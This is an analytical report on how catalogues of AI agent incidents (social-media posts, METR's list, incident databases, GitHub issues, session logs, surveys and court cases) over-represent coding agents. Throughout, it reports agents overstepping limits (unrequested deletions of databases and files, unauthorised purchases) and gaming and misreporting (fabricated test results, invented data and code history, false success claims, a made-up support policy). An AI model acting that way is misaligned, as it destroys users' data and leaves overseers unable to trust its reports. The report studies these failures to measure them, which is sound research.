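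The model's scoring seems reasonable. On 52 test posts, its agreement with the human consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the two human reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. The larger distortions come from who posts and what they can show.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that X users tend to be technology professionals and AI enthusiasts. They therefore expect reports on X to over-represent coding agents and professional uses, and to under-represent consumer chatbots and applications in healthcare, education and government. They add that less technical users may not recognise such behaviour as worth reporting. They also say that confidentiality may prevent developers inside companies from sharing transcripts, which would reduce the over-representation of coding agents.

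The requirement for an image or a shared chat probably adds to the over-representation of coding agents. Under the scoring rules, a claim without any evidence gets a 2. A coding agent usually displays its commands, and sometimes its reasoning, on the developer's screen. A customer can take a screenshot of a support chat, but it would show the agent's replies and not what the agent did to the order. A telephone agent leaves no image.

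The subject matter also favours coding agents, and this may matter as much as the choice of platform. Nobody can show that an agent overstepped its limits without knowing what they were. Developers set many of these limits themselves, for example by starting an agent in read-only mode or telling it not to publish code without permission, and several of the 698 incidents are breaches of this kind. A retailer writes the rules for its support agent and the customer never sees them, so a customer who is denied a refund cannot tell whether the agent broke its instructions or followed them. Under the scoring prompt, the model must assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and most customer service failures would look like ordinary errors.

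Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not publish the share of incidents that involve coding agents, but they describe 26 incidents as examples of particular behaviours. Twelve clearly involve a coding agent or software work, such as an agent that repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard, then invented data to make the fix look real. Four more are ambiguous, and the rest involve chatbots or agents that handled things like email and chat accounts. Coding therefore accounts for 46% to 62% of the examples. The researchers picked the examples for variety, so they are weak evidence about all 698 incidents, but they do not support the idea that nearly all of the incidents involve coding.

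Many of the incidents that caused harm involved the destruction of software and data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the harm was generally limited because agents currently work mostly with code, data and software infrastructure. This amounts to the heavy-use explanation, but they give no usage figures to support it.

#### The rise in reports

The Observatory counted 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so general complaints about AI cannot explain the increase. But neither comparison measures how many people were running agents, or for how long, and several new coding models and agents came out during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, more capable models and changes in reporting among the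 possible causes and do not choose between them.

The Observatory gave newer figures to the *Guardian*. It had recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that the total for 2026 had passed 1,600 by late August.

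July made headlines as a record month, but the Observatory had already recorded 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. If July's total was only a little above that, June's was around 160, about half the level of early spring. Either the count fell steeply and recovered, or the Observatory changed how it counts. The figures do not show a steady rise in either case, and a count that can halve and double within months is a weak basis for comparing kinds of agent across different periods.

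The same news also shows how one catalogue's records can end up in another. The OECD's news-based monitor has one entry for the story about July's figures, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). That entry covers more than 300 incidents from the Observatory, and readers can't tell from it how many involved coding.

### What AI companies choose to disclose

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compiled the list for a report on risks from the most advanced ones. It found 18 of the cases in its own capability tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other 2 anonymously. None came from news stories, court rulings or users' posts.

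METR hand-picked the 18 from more than 100 solutions it had found in which a model cheated on a test, choosing those that looked most interesting in a quick review. For the 24, METR had an AI agent search public documents and included every individual incident with enough detail. METR believes that most of these happened in real use. Of the 24, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which are documents published about a new model's abilities and behaviour, and the other 3 came from an OpenAI blog post.

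This is an extreme case of dependence on one source. If Anthropic had left the anecdotes out of its system cards, the list would have 23 cases instead of 44, even though the agents would have behaved the same. Thirteen of those 21 anecdotes come from the card for the Mythos Preview model and only one from the card for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have misbehaved more, but Anthropic may equally have looked harder or written more. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about their registry, in which companies with well-developed disclosure programmes become more visible.

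Companies rarely provide this kind of information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the filings that companies must submit to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies behind the systems had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. By contrast, companies supplied 26 of METR's 44 cases, or 59%. METR's list therefore covers failures that the news-based catalogues would probably never have found.

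METR does not say on its page what share of the 44 cases involve coding agents. The share is probably high, for reasons that have little to do with how readily developers post about failures. An AI company can most easily observe the agents its own staff use, and many of its staff write software. Cheating is also easiest to spot on tasks that a program can mark automatically, as many software tasks can be. If most of the 44 cases did involve coding agents, that would show that these agents can dominate a collection even without posts on X, but not that they misbehave more, since the companies and METR may have been watching them more closely.

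METR says routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. But an incident that left no usable log would have had little chance of making the list, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

### News coverage and the AI Incident Database

There are good reasons to expect catalogues that depend on news to under-represent coding agents. Mengesha and colleagues thought that consumer-facing failures with vocal victims were most likely to reach a database. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect news to favour events that are novel, emotive, centred on a human story or measurably harmful, and to miss technical and niche failures.

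Most of the public record of AI incidents comes from news reports. Allmendinger and colleagues combined the AIID, the OECD's news-based monitor and a third catalogue, AIAAIC, and had 9,001 incidents after merging duplicates. About two-thirds, 6,129, came only from the OECD's monitor. One of their examples fits the prediction: in November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But the prediction might hold for chatbots and not for agents.

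The AI Incident Database's own labels allow a rough test. In late November 2026, its *AI agent systems* page listed 73 different incidents. Judging by their titles, 23 involve an agent that went wrong in ordinary use, of which 14 involve coding agents and 9 involve other agents. Nearly all of the other 50 involve attackers or security testers who used or exploited agents, or agents that AI companies and other organisations were running for evaluation, training or research.

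That makes coding's share 61%, so the prediction that coding agents would be scarce looks wrong. However, the count may miss some incidents, because the page groups them by the role that a company, person or system played, such as developer or harmed party, and displays at most two for each role. Titles also sometimes give too little information to classify an incident. Labelling may affect the count too. The 23 include no customer-service agent, but an airline's support bot may well be labelled a "chatbot" instead.

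Coding's share of incidents depends heavily on how a coding agent is defined. Six of the 14 coding incidents damaged or interrupted live databases, infrastructure or services. If incidents are classified by task, these six count as operations failures, and coding's share falls from 61% to 35%.

If the 23 incidents were a random draw from a larger stream of reportable failures, the 95% confidence interval for coding's share by product would run from about 41% to 78%. That range includes 50%, coding's share of tool calls in Anthropic's sample. So if failures rise in proportion to tool calls, heavy use could account for the AIID's numbers without a higher failure rate or easier reporting. The range excludes 30%, roughly the share of technical workers among users of Comet and Claude. If use is measured by number of users instead, coding agents would have between 1.6 and 8 times as many records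 per unit of use as other agents.

The number of reports attached to each incident is another sign of what gets attention. The 14 coding incidents average 2.9 reports each (40 in total), and the 9 others average 1.6 (14 in total). Journalists and editors evidently do not consider coding failures too technical to cover. Both averages are small compared with the report counts for agents that broke into other people's systems. The database holds 34 reports on a spying campaign in which a Chinese state-linked group allegedly used Claude Code, and 12 on OpenAI models that reportedly compromised the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

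The prediction fits the incidents better if it is about kinds of failure rather than kinds of agent. Eight of the 14 coding incidents are deletions of files or databases, which a reader can understand without technical knowledge. One is an outage, and three are leaks of images or credentials. In one of the other two, an agent published a blog post attacking a programmer who had rejected its code, and in the other, an agent completed a task that a project had reserved for a newcomer. None of the 14 is an ordinary bad code change. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AIID had captured only a small fraction of their incidents. Those it did capture include some of the most striking, such as the hostile blog post and the deletion of a user's entire D: drive.

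Most of the nine other incidents were failures outside coding that still happened to people in or near the technology industry. In three of them, the agent was handling email for, respectively, a director of AI alignment at Meta, the founder of an investment firm and the founder of an AI product. Two more happened inside Meta. This pattern suggests that the user's profession affects whether a failure is recorded at least as much as the type of agent does. If an assistant sent the wrong email for a travel agent or a school secretary, the incident would be much less likely to end up in the database.

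### Two deleted databases

Nearly every stage of the July 2025 deletion on Replit was public. The user was Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, and the AI Incident Database's *LLM-integrated code assistants* page lists both as harmed, along with the users of the deleted database. Besides deleting the data, the agent reportedly produced fabricated test results and fake data. It also wrongly claimed that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible, and this delayed the recovery. The deletion was hard to miss, but the false claim might have gone unnoticed if Lemkin had believed it and not checked. A customer told by a support agent that a refund is impossible has no similar way to check.

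The story of the Replit deletion appeared first on X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for choosing the platform, and add that the attention forced Replit to update its agent. The AIID then created a record dated 18 July 2025, which now has five reports attached. The Agent Incident Registry also has a record, in which Kumar and colleagues class the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a coding task that the user had delegated. Adding up the catalogues would therefore count the deletion twice. The Observatory does not include it, because its data begin in October 2025.

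A year later, in July 2026, the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for testing on a local machine. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly ran the project's tests and then started a clean-up, which emptied the users table and everything linked to it. The project's settings contained the address of the live database instead of a test database, so the clean-up erased real data.

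It is less clear here than in the Replit case that the agent was to blame. The agent started a clean-up that nobody had asked for, but a person had presumably put the wrong address in the settings, and a programmer who ran the same clean-up by hand would probably have done the same damage. It still counts as an agent failure, because the agent did something its user did not want. Lemos could report the exact command and the faulty setting, which required access to the code and the ability to read it. If a retailer's support agent had wiped a customer's account because of a similar mistake, the customer would have seen only a failed login.

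The AIID's record of the event contains four reports. OpenAI later acknowledged receiving reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards. Lemos was one of several people affected. Three days before his loss, the same model had reportedly deleted most of the files in the home directory of Matt Shumer, an AI investor, after one of its sub-agents misread the location of a folder during a clean-up. The AIID gives the two deletions separate records, although they involve the same model and product and a similar mistake.

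Two such records in one week also suggest that failures may not reach a catalogue independently of one another. Once a well-known person has posted about a deletion, others with the same problem are more likely to recognise it, post about it themselves and find an interested journalist. A burst of records may then reflect increased attention as much as an increase in failures. This effect probably adds more records for coding agents than for other agents, because users of coding agents read one another's posts.

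## GitHub issues and session logs

Catalogues built from news reports mostly record dramatic failures. GitHub also holds many ordinary ones, and researchers who studied them disagree widely about how destructive coding agents are. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, rated 27% of the failures they confirmed in GitHub issues as critical. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found hard-to-reverse damage in fewer than 0.1% of the failures in session logs. The agents were similar, so most of the gap must come from which failures developers report and how researchers select and rate them.

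### What developers leave in public

Outsiders can study coding agents because many software projects do their work in public. Anyone can read a public project's issue tracker and its version history, which lists every saved change with its author and date. Some projects also contain session logs.

Many agents leave recognisable traces in a project. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists traces found by reading the agents' documentation and inspecting projects that used them. These include configuration files, the names of authors credited with changes, and pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers can accept or reject. A search for one trace, an Anthropic email address, returned about 2.7 million matches in October 2025.

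*Agentic Much?* (2026) uses such traces to measure how widely open-source projects have adopted coding agents. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searches the histories of 7,643 projects with published security advisories, looking for signs such as an instruction file named CLAUDE.md. A trace shows that somebody used an agent, but not whether the agent failed.

Session logs show much more than GitHub issues do. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects logs from developers who switched on Entire.io's public logging tool, which stores each session alongside the project's code. The collection has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. It includes the developers' requests, the agents' replies and tool calls, and, for more than 6,600 sessions, the model's written reasoning, which incident databases usually lack.

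The developers in *SWE-chat* are early adopters who chose to publish their work, and later studies reuse their sessions. *SWE-Together* (2026), a test for coding agents, consists entirely of sessions that developers released, some of them from *SWE-chat*. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates the users of coding agents, draws on the 109 sessions in *SWE-Together* and adds others from a newer release of *SWE-chat*. *SWE-WhatIf* includes only projects with at least 10 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), and 82 of its 89 tasks are in English. Findings shared by several of these studies may therefore come from the same small group of developers.

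Open-source browsing agents on GitHub normally have issue trackers too, and so does the software that people use to build support or office agents. But the people who file issues are usually developers building or installing the agent. A shopper or clerk affected by a failure is unlikely to know that the tracker exists.

Public session logs from coding agents have no obvious counterpart in other fields. A developer who has already decided to publish code can publish the log with it, but a support conversation may contain a customer's name, address and order. The large usage studies of Comet and Cowork relied on data held by the companies that make those products.

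### Failures that developers reported

Al Hasan and Biswas looked for "operational safety" failures, meaning unintended harm during ordinary work with no attacker involved. They started with 19 systems and dropped six because their issue trackers consisted mostly of interface bugs, local setup errors and API problems. The remaining 13 trackers supplied 16,586 issues, which three language models reduced to 789 candidates by majority vote. Three human reviewers then removed setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and bugs without any operational effect. That left 547 confirmed failures, or 3.3% of the original issues.

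In 221 of the 547 issues, the agent broke an explicit instruction. In 134 it destroyed something without permission, and in 86 it claimed without evidence to have done something (an issue can fall into several categories). In one case, Claude Code set up an expensive cloud database for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. The setup should have cost about $30. In another, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session.

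Al Hasan and Biswas scored the severity of each failure from 1 to 5. A score of 5, "critical", means immediate and irreversible harm, such as the cloud bill. A score of 4, "high", means severe harm that people can repair with a lot of manual work, such as when an agent invented a history of code changes to hide its errors. The researchers rated 150 failures critical and 176 high, together 60% of all the failures.

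Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the concentration of failures in a few tools, such as Claude Code, to those tools' popularity and busy issue trackers. They give no percentage, but at least 19 of the issues they cite come from Claude Code's tracker, and the highest-numbered of these is number 16,518. The whole study covers 16,586 issues from 13 trackers. These figures suggest that Claude Code could have supplied most of the material, but they do not establish its share, because GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence and the researchers may not have collected every issue. If Claude Code did supply most of it, the 60% describes Claude Code's tracker better than it describes coding agents in general.

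Al Hasan and Biswas say they cannot estimate the probability of failure for any task because they collected failures rather than runs. They therefore have no measure of exposure for the formula for expected records. They add that issue trackers inherently favour severe, easily observed failures and probably under-represent use inside companies.

They don't always keep to this. Bug fixing and setup account for more than 65% of the failures they collected, and they conclude that letting an agent change a codebase makes a serious breakdown more likely. The 65% doesn't support that conclusion without data on how often people use agents for bug fixing. They also report that 65.1% of the bug-fixing failures were of high or critical severity, whereas more than half of the documentation failures were milder. That comparison doesn't depend on how common each task is, but it does depend on which failures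 people report. Bug fixes that simply don't work are routine, so developers may only report the ones that do serious damage. The conclusion is probably right anyway, since an agent with read-only access can't delete files, but these issues are weak evidence for it.

### Failures in session logs

Tang and colleagues used session logs, so they didn't need anyone to file a report. They collected 14,789 sessions that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and stored in public projects, and added 5,785 from a smaller, earlier release of *SWE-chat*. The combined 20,574 sessions come from 1,639 projects and date from September 2024 to April 2026.

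They call each failure an episode of "misalignment", meaning that the agent did not do what the developer asked for or meant. An episode counts only if the developer visibly corrects the agent or pushes back, so mistakes that the developer quietly fixes by hand or never notices are left out.

GPT-5.4 read the sessions and proposed 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, the model rejected almost half as unsupported by the conversation, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

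The count depends heavily on how failure is defined. *SWE-chat* found that developers push back against the agent's output in 41% of turns. Tang and colleagues, who cite that figure, found only about 5 episodes per 100 user turns in command-line sessions drawn mostly from the same collection.

The episodes were mostly mild:

- 90.50% cost the developer only effort or trust. In one, a developer asked for a list to be split into pages, and the agent made it scroll endlessly instead.
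- 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a program so that it no longer ran.
- 0.07%, or 11 episodes, did damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent changed a company's login system in a way that, according to the developer, destroyed existing users' data. It then proposed changes that would have deleted the data again.

The paper's abstract contrasts the 90.50% with irreversible damage, which makes agents sound more destructive than the results do. The remaining episodes include damage that was easily reversed, so about 99% of all episodes caused no irreversible damage.

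The severity ratings are among the least reliable parts of the study. GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts' final severity label in only 64% of test cases, and the two experts had initially agreed with each other in 71%. Tang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to rerun their method on 500 sessions. The two models differed mainly on whether to label a case as wasted effort or easily reversed damage. The share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%, though 2% would be almost 30 times the original 0.07%.

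Logs also leave out harm that is discovered later. The session that produced the $2,400 cloud bill would have looked like a success, because the developer saw nothing wrong for six months. Many people who publish their logs are also presumably working on small projects, with no paying customers or live database to lose.

#### Overstated success

In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported the state of its own work, typically by saying that something worked when it did not. That comes to about 18 such episodes per 100 sessions.

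Severe overstatement is much rarer. A language-model judge compared agents' claims with their logs in 8,600 sessions, taken from *SWE-chat* and from one research group's own coding work, and found severe overstatement in 1.8% of them. Overstatement counted as severe if the claim was flagrantly false or had serious consequences, but an honest misreading of a test result didn't count. In one case, an agent tried to ask the user questions, but a broken tool returned an empty answer 16 times. The agent made up the answers and saved them as the user's decisions.

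The judge didn't require the developer to object, so it could also catch misreports that the developer believed. It still needed proof in the transcript, and it had trouble detecting when agents misled people by leaving things out. On these figures, perhaps one misreport in ten is severe, though the two counts use different definitions and only partly overlapping sessions.

### The same kind of agent, two pictures of damage

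Putting the issues and the session logs side by side shows how much the source of the evidence matters.

| | Issues (Al Hasan and Biswas) | Session logs (Tang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures rated | 547 | 16,118 |
| Highest level | 150 critical (27.4%) | 11 hard to reverse (0.07%) |
| Next level | 176 high (32.2%) | 1,361 easily reversed (8.4%) |
| Everything else | 221 (40.4%) | 14,746 (91.5%) |

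The share of failures at the highest level is about 400 times as large in the issues as in the logs.

Differences between the agents explain little of this gap. About 80% of the command-line sessions in the logs used Claude Code, which also features heavily in the issues. The share of hard-to-reverse damage in command-line sessions was 0.11%, still about 250 times smaller than the share of critical failures in the issues.

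The researchers' selection of issues could explain much more of the gap. Al Hasan and Biswas discarded bugs with no operational effect, whereas Tang and colleagues kept a complaint about endless scrolling. The 150 critical failures are only 0.9% of all 16,586 issues, and using that share shrinks the gap from 400-fold to about 13-fold. This overcorrects, because many of the discarded issues were feature requests or setup problems, not agent failures. Selection therefore accounts for a factor between 1 and 30.

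The severity scales don't match either. Al Hasan and Biswas rate the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code as critical harm. On the other scale, the same deletion might be "easily reversed" if the version history still had a copy. An invented history of code changes, which they rate as high, might count only as a loss of trust. High and critical failures make up 60% on their scale, while damage of any kind makes up 8.5% on the other, a sevenfold difference.

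How strongly would developers have to favour severe failures for reporting to explain the whole gap? Assume for the moment that the two scales match. Then

$$\frac{\text{severe issues}}{\text{milder issues}} = \frac{\text{severe episodes}}{\text{milder episodes}} \times \frac{r_{\text{severe}}}{r_{\text{milder}}}$$

where $r$ is the reporting probability, which here covers both the developer's decision to write an issue and the researchers' decision to keep it. If "critical" corresponds to "hard to reverse", the left side is 150/397 and the ratio of episodes is 11/16,107. A severe failure would have to be about 550 times as likely as a milder one to end up in the collection of issues. If "high or critical" corresponds to damage of any kind, it would have to be about 16 times as likely.

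Someone who has lost a database to a coding agent might write an issue one time in ten. A developer whose agent ignores a formatting rule will usually just repeat the rule, and might write an issue one time in five thousand. These rates are invented, but they would make a lost database 500 times as likely to be reported as an ignored formatting rule.

The data don't show how much of the gap is due to reporting. If we use the sevenfold comparison and put back all the discarded issues, developers' choices about what to report would explain none of the gap. This is hard to believe, because people rarely write up a problem they solved by sending the agent one more sentence. Reporting and selection together probably account for most of the gap, and mismatched scales add a factor that could be anywhere from small to very large. Having the same people rate a few hundred issues and a few hundred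 episodes on a single scale would reduce this uncertainty and take fairly little work.

#### Most severe failures probably go unreported too

Even serious damage seems to reach issue trackers only occasionally. The logs contain about one hard-to-reverse failure per 1,900 sessions. With only 11 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 1,000 to one in 3,700, assuming the cases are independent.

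If each of Codex's roughly 5 million weekly users ran one session a week and the agent failed at the rate in the logs, Codex alone would produce about 2,700 of these failures every week. Al Hasan and Biswas found 150 critical failures in 13 trackers over at least eight months. People used coding agents less then, and those who publish their logs are not typical users, but these factors seem unlikely to account for the whole difference.

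Developers therefore seem to report only a tiny fraction of severe failures, but coding agents' failures can still be over-represented if users of other agents report an even smaller fraction of theirs. A fair comparison would use failures of similar severity from the same kind of source. Comparing coding failures from issue trackers with office failures from session logs would make coding agents look far more dangerous even if they were no worse.

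### Which faults are visible on GitHub

The source also affects which kinds of failure appear. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) classified 1,196 failures from GitHub and 397 from research papers. The failures came from many kinds of agents, not only coding agents. Failures of an external API or tool made up 26.3% of the GitHub records (315) but 2.8% of those from the literature (11). Planning failures made up 0.7% of the GitHub records and 8.1% of those from the literature.

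A failed API call usually produces an error message that one developer can paste into an issue and another can act on, while a poor plan may only lead to a mediocre result. Researchers look for planning failures because they want to know how well models reason. Li and colleagues therefore treat the gap between the two sources as a difference in what each makes visible, and do not infer from it how often either kind of failure happens.

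The 1,196 GitHub failures come from only 467 issues and pull requests, because Li and colleagues split each one into separate faults. The failures cluster at the stage where an agent carries out its task. A few large projects were not responsible for this pattern, which barely changed when the researchers left out the ten largest. The GitHub searches end between May and August 2025, so they predate most of the current generation of agents.

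Almost half of the GitHub failures (47.5%) had a cause outside the agent. An outage at another company's service is not the agent's failure unless the agent then does something unwanted or conceals the problem. Al Hasan and Biswas dropped six issue trackers because API and usage problems dominated them. This excluded much of what Li and colleagues counted most often, which helps explain why disobedient agents are prominent in Al Hasan and Biswas's study, while broken connections are prominent in Li and colleagues' study.

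Al Hasan and Biswas also compared their issues with 185 research papers and found a similar mismatch. Broken instructions appeared in 221 issues but only 2 papers. Agents' attempts to use software packages that don't exist appeared in 6 papers but only 1 issue. A developer whose program needs a nonexistent package gets an error immediately and can fix it in a minute, so has little reason to report it.

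### Coding failures inside a company

Public projects reveal little about coding agents inside companies, where much professional programming takes place. Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, had access to sessions from Meta's own developers. They randomly sampled about 42,900 sessions over five weeks and used language models to look for four kinds of misbehaviour. They found at least one in about 29% of the sessions:

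| Misbehaviour | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
| Repeatedly failed to use a tool | 14.02% |
| Made changes nobody requested | 6.62% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.21% |

These detectors could raise a flag even when no developer had objected. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of a detector's flags to be correct, so up to a fifth could be false alarms.

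Failures appear to be roughly as common in the public logs. Tang and colleagues found misalignment in 51.9% of sessions that followed a session with misalignment in the same project, and in 33.6% of other sessions. If those probabilities stayed constant, about 41% of sessions would contain at least one episode of misalignment. The two studies define failure differently, so the comparison is rough, but minor failures are evidently common in both settings.

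Ignored instructions and unrequested changes are both common in the public logs, so Nanda and colleagues overstate when they say that their categories capture failures "invisible in public datasets". The phrase is more accurate for failures that are unlikely to reach an issue tracker, such as loops. Loops made up about 12% of the misbehaviour flagged at Meta but only 2 of the 547 failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed. A developer can stop a looping agent without reporting it, and a loop that did no damage would have failed the researchers' filter even if somebody had reported it.

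Nanda and colleagues did not rate severity, so their figures can't show whether coding agents do more serious damage inside companies than in public projects. The damage could be more serious because a company's agents are more likely to work near live systems and customer data, or less serious because large companies tend to have backups and to restrict what an agent can touch. Even without a duty of confidentiality, a developer at a company has less reason to post about a deletion, because an internal team may be able to fix it. Such a failure may then be about as hard for outsiders to see as an office agent's mistake.

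## Cases, complaints and surveys outside software

Developers file issues and leave session logs, which researchers can count. For other kinds of agent, the public evidence is mostly single cases and surveys. The well-known cases suggest that a failure outside software becomes public if the victim is technical, or if a court, a journalist or a researcher gets involved. If that is right, coding agents are probably prominent partly because their users are mostly technical and can report failures more easily. Nine cases across four kinds of agent allow a rough test of this.

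### Two policies that did not exist

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied for a partial refund and learned from the airline's staff that the chatbot was wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

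Moffatt, who had no lawyer, proved the chatbot's failure with a screenshot. That was enough because the failure was in the chatbot's words, which the tribunal could compare with Air Canada's own web page on bereavement travel. Moffatt did not need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it.

Air Canada had known about the error for a year when the ruling came out on 14 February 2024. On 8 February 2023, a representative admitted to Moffatt by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada also offered Moffatt a $200 coupon. If Moffatt had accepted it and dropped the matter, the failure would probably not have become public.

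Moffatt discovered the chatbot's error because it promised him a reduction that staff refused to honour. If the chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that no reduction existed, the passenger would have lost the same money and probably never known. Most customer-service failures that reach a tribunal are therefore likely to be broken promises, even if chatbots wrongly deny customers' requests just as often.

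The customers in the second case were programmers. In April 2025, users of the code editor Cursor were logged out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how people who contacted support got an email from "Sam", who called the logouts expected behaviour under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email said that each subscription was limited to one device and called this a core security feature. There was no such policy, and Sam was a bot. A user posted about it on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and other users began cancelling their subscriptions.

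These developers noticed a bad policy but didn't realise that an AI system had made it up. dev.ua reports that the programmer who received the email didn't know Sam wasn't human, and readers on Reddit took the post as confirmation of a real change. Cursor identified the cause three hours later, when a representative replied that the answer came from an AI support bot. Cofounder Michael Truell then apologised on both sites, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

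Technical skill therefore seems to have mattered less here than having a place to complain. The users shared a forum that the company read, and they could punish the company within hours by cancelling. If a furniture shop had used the same bot, each customer would probably have argued with it separately.

Neither system clearly counts as an agent. Air Canada's chatbot apparently only gave information, and Goldman distinguishes Cursor's mistake from one made by an autonomous agent completing tasks. Two of the best-known customer-service failures are both false statements, perhaps partly because customers can prove them from the messages they received.

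More ordinary failures tend to become public as remarks to journalists. Goldman also quotes Melanie Warrick, the cofounder of a healthcare AI company, who reported a persistent fault in Cursor, got the same canned, probably AI-written reply several times, and stopped using the product. A year later, in *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots*, Small (2026) quoted a Californian who had told CNBC that they hated such chatbots. An incident catalogue could not include that remark because it mentions no company, date or mistake.

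### What customer surveys measure

Surveys reach customers who would never post about a failure, but the ones on AI customer service mostly measure how people feel about it. The most quoted figure, from Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025), is that nearly one in five consumers who had used AI for customer service saw no benefits from it. Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer experience, calls this a failure rate and puts it at almost four times the rate for AI use in general.

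The survey question can measure how many people found AI service useless, but it does not give an error rate, because it will count some false answers as successes and some correct ones as failures. On the day of the booking, Moffatt would presumably have reported a benefit, since the chatbot seemed to have saved about 650 dollars. A customer correctly refused a refund for asking too late might report no benefit.

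The fourfold gap is hard to interpret too. People mostly open a general chatbot because they expect it to help, whereas a company may make customers go through a support bot before they can reach its staff. Some of the gap could come from customers who never wanted to talk to a bot. The comparison is also with AI use of every kind, so it doesn't show how customer service compares with coding.

YouGov surveyed more than 4,700 consumers in North America and the UK for the software company Pegasystems, and 46% said that AI customer service rarely or never leads to a successful outcome, according to Customer Experience Dive's *Consumers prefer talking to people in customer service*. That is more than twice the Qualtrics figure, but respondents were giving a general opinion, so someone who had had one bad conversation, or had only heard about other people's, could still answer "rarely".

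Neither survey gives the share of conversations that fail, because both count people. A customer with one failure in ten conversations and a customer with nine in ten each count once. Estimating that share would require asking customers about a specific recent conversation and checking their answers against the company's log.

Customer ratings have a similar weakness because they reflect how a conversation felt. In Qualtrics' *The future of customer service*, AI scored 0.33 points higher for friendliness than for understanding, the widest such gap among the behaviours studied. A friendly, confident but false answer should score well, since customers submit their ratings before they discover the error.

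Surveys are more useful on what customers do afterwards. In Britain, 31% of consumers say nothing directly to the company after a bad experience, according to CXM's *Qualtrics’ UK Consumer Research Highlights Low Trust in AI*. The figure covers bad experiences of every kind, including those with human staff, and only those that people noticed. Up to 69% may well complain to the company, but it has no reason to publish their complaints. This suggests that customers' silence is not the main obstacle to a public record of failures.

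Some customers leave after a bad experience with a chatbot. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, reported in September that only 27% of customers would be willing to try a chatbot again after such an experience. The survey measured intentions, and many customers will have to use the chatbot again if it is the only way to reach the company.

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March and found that they were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot to resolve a service problem. The survey doesn't show which tools make more mistakes, but customers' choice of tool affects where evidence of those mistakes is recorded. If an outside assistant gives a customer bad advice about a refund, the retailer has no log of the conversation and may never learn why the customer asked for the wrong thing.

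Complaints to regulators and tribunals are better evidence in one respect, since each normally comes with a company, a date and an account of the loss, but they are still hard to count by cause. The first line of the ruling on Moffatt's claim describes it as a dispute about a refund for a bereavement fare. Anyone sorting such disputes by subject would file it under fares and find the chatbot only by reading further. Customers who didn't know they were dealing with a bot could not mention it. Complaint data can therefore give a minimum number of AI failures, and the true number could be far higher.

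### A purchase and a place in a gym class

Many of the publicised failures of agents on the web come from tests. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a series of disclosures about agents that hacked or deceived during controlled experiments. Far fewer of the public failures come from ordinary use, such as running an errand for someone.

In one early case, OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, reportedly made an unauthorised purchase of $31.43 through the grocery service Instacart, despite a safeguard that should have prevented it, according to the AI Incident Database. The customer was Geoffrey Fowler, then a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*. An unwanted charge is easy to notice, and Fowler could report it in his newspaper. His use only just counts as ordinary, because a columnist trying out a new product is also partly testing it.

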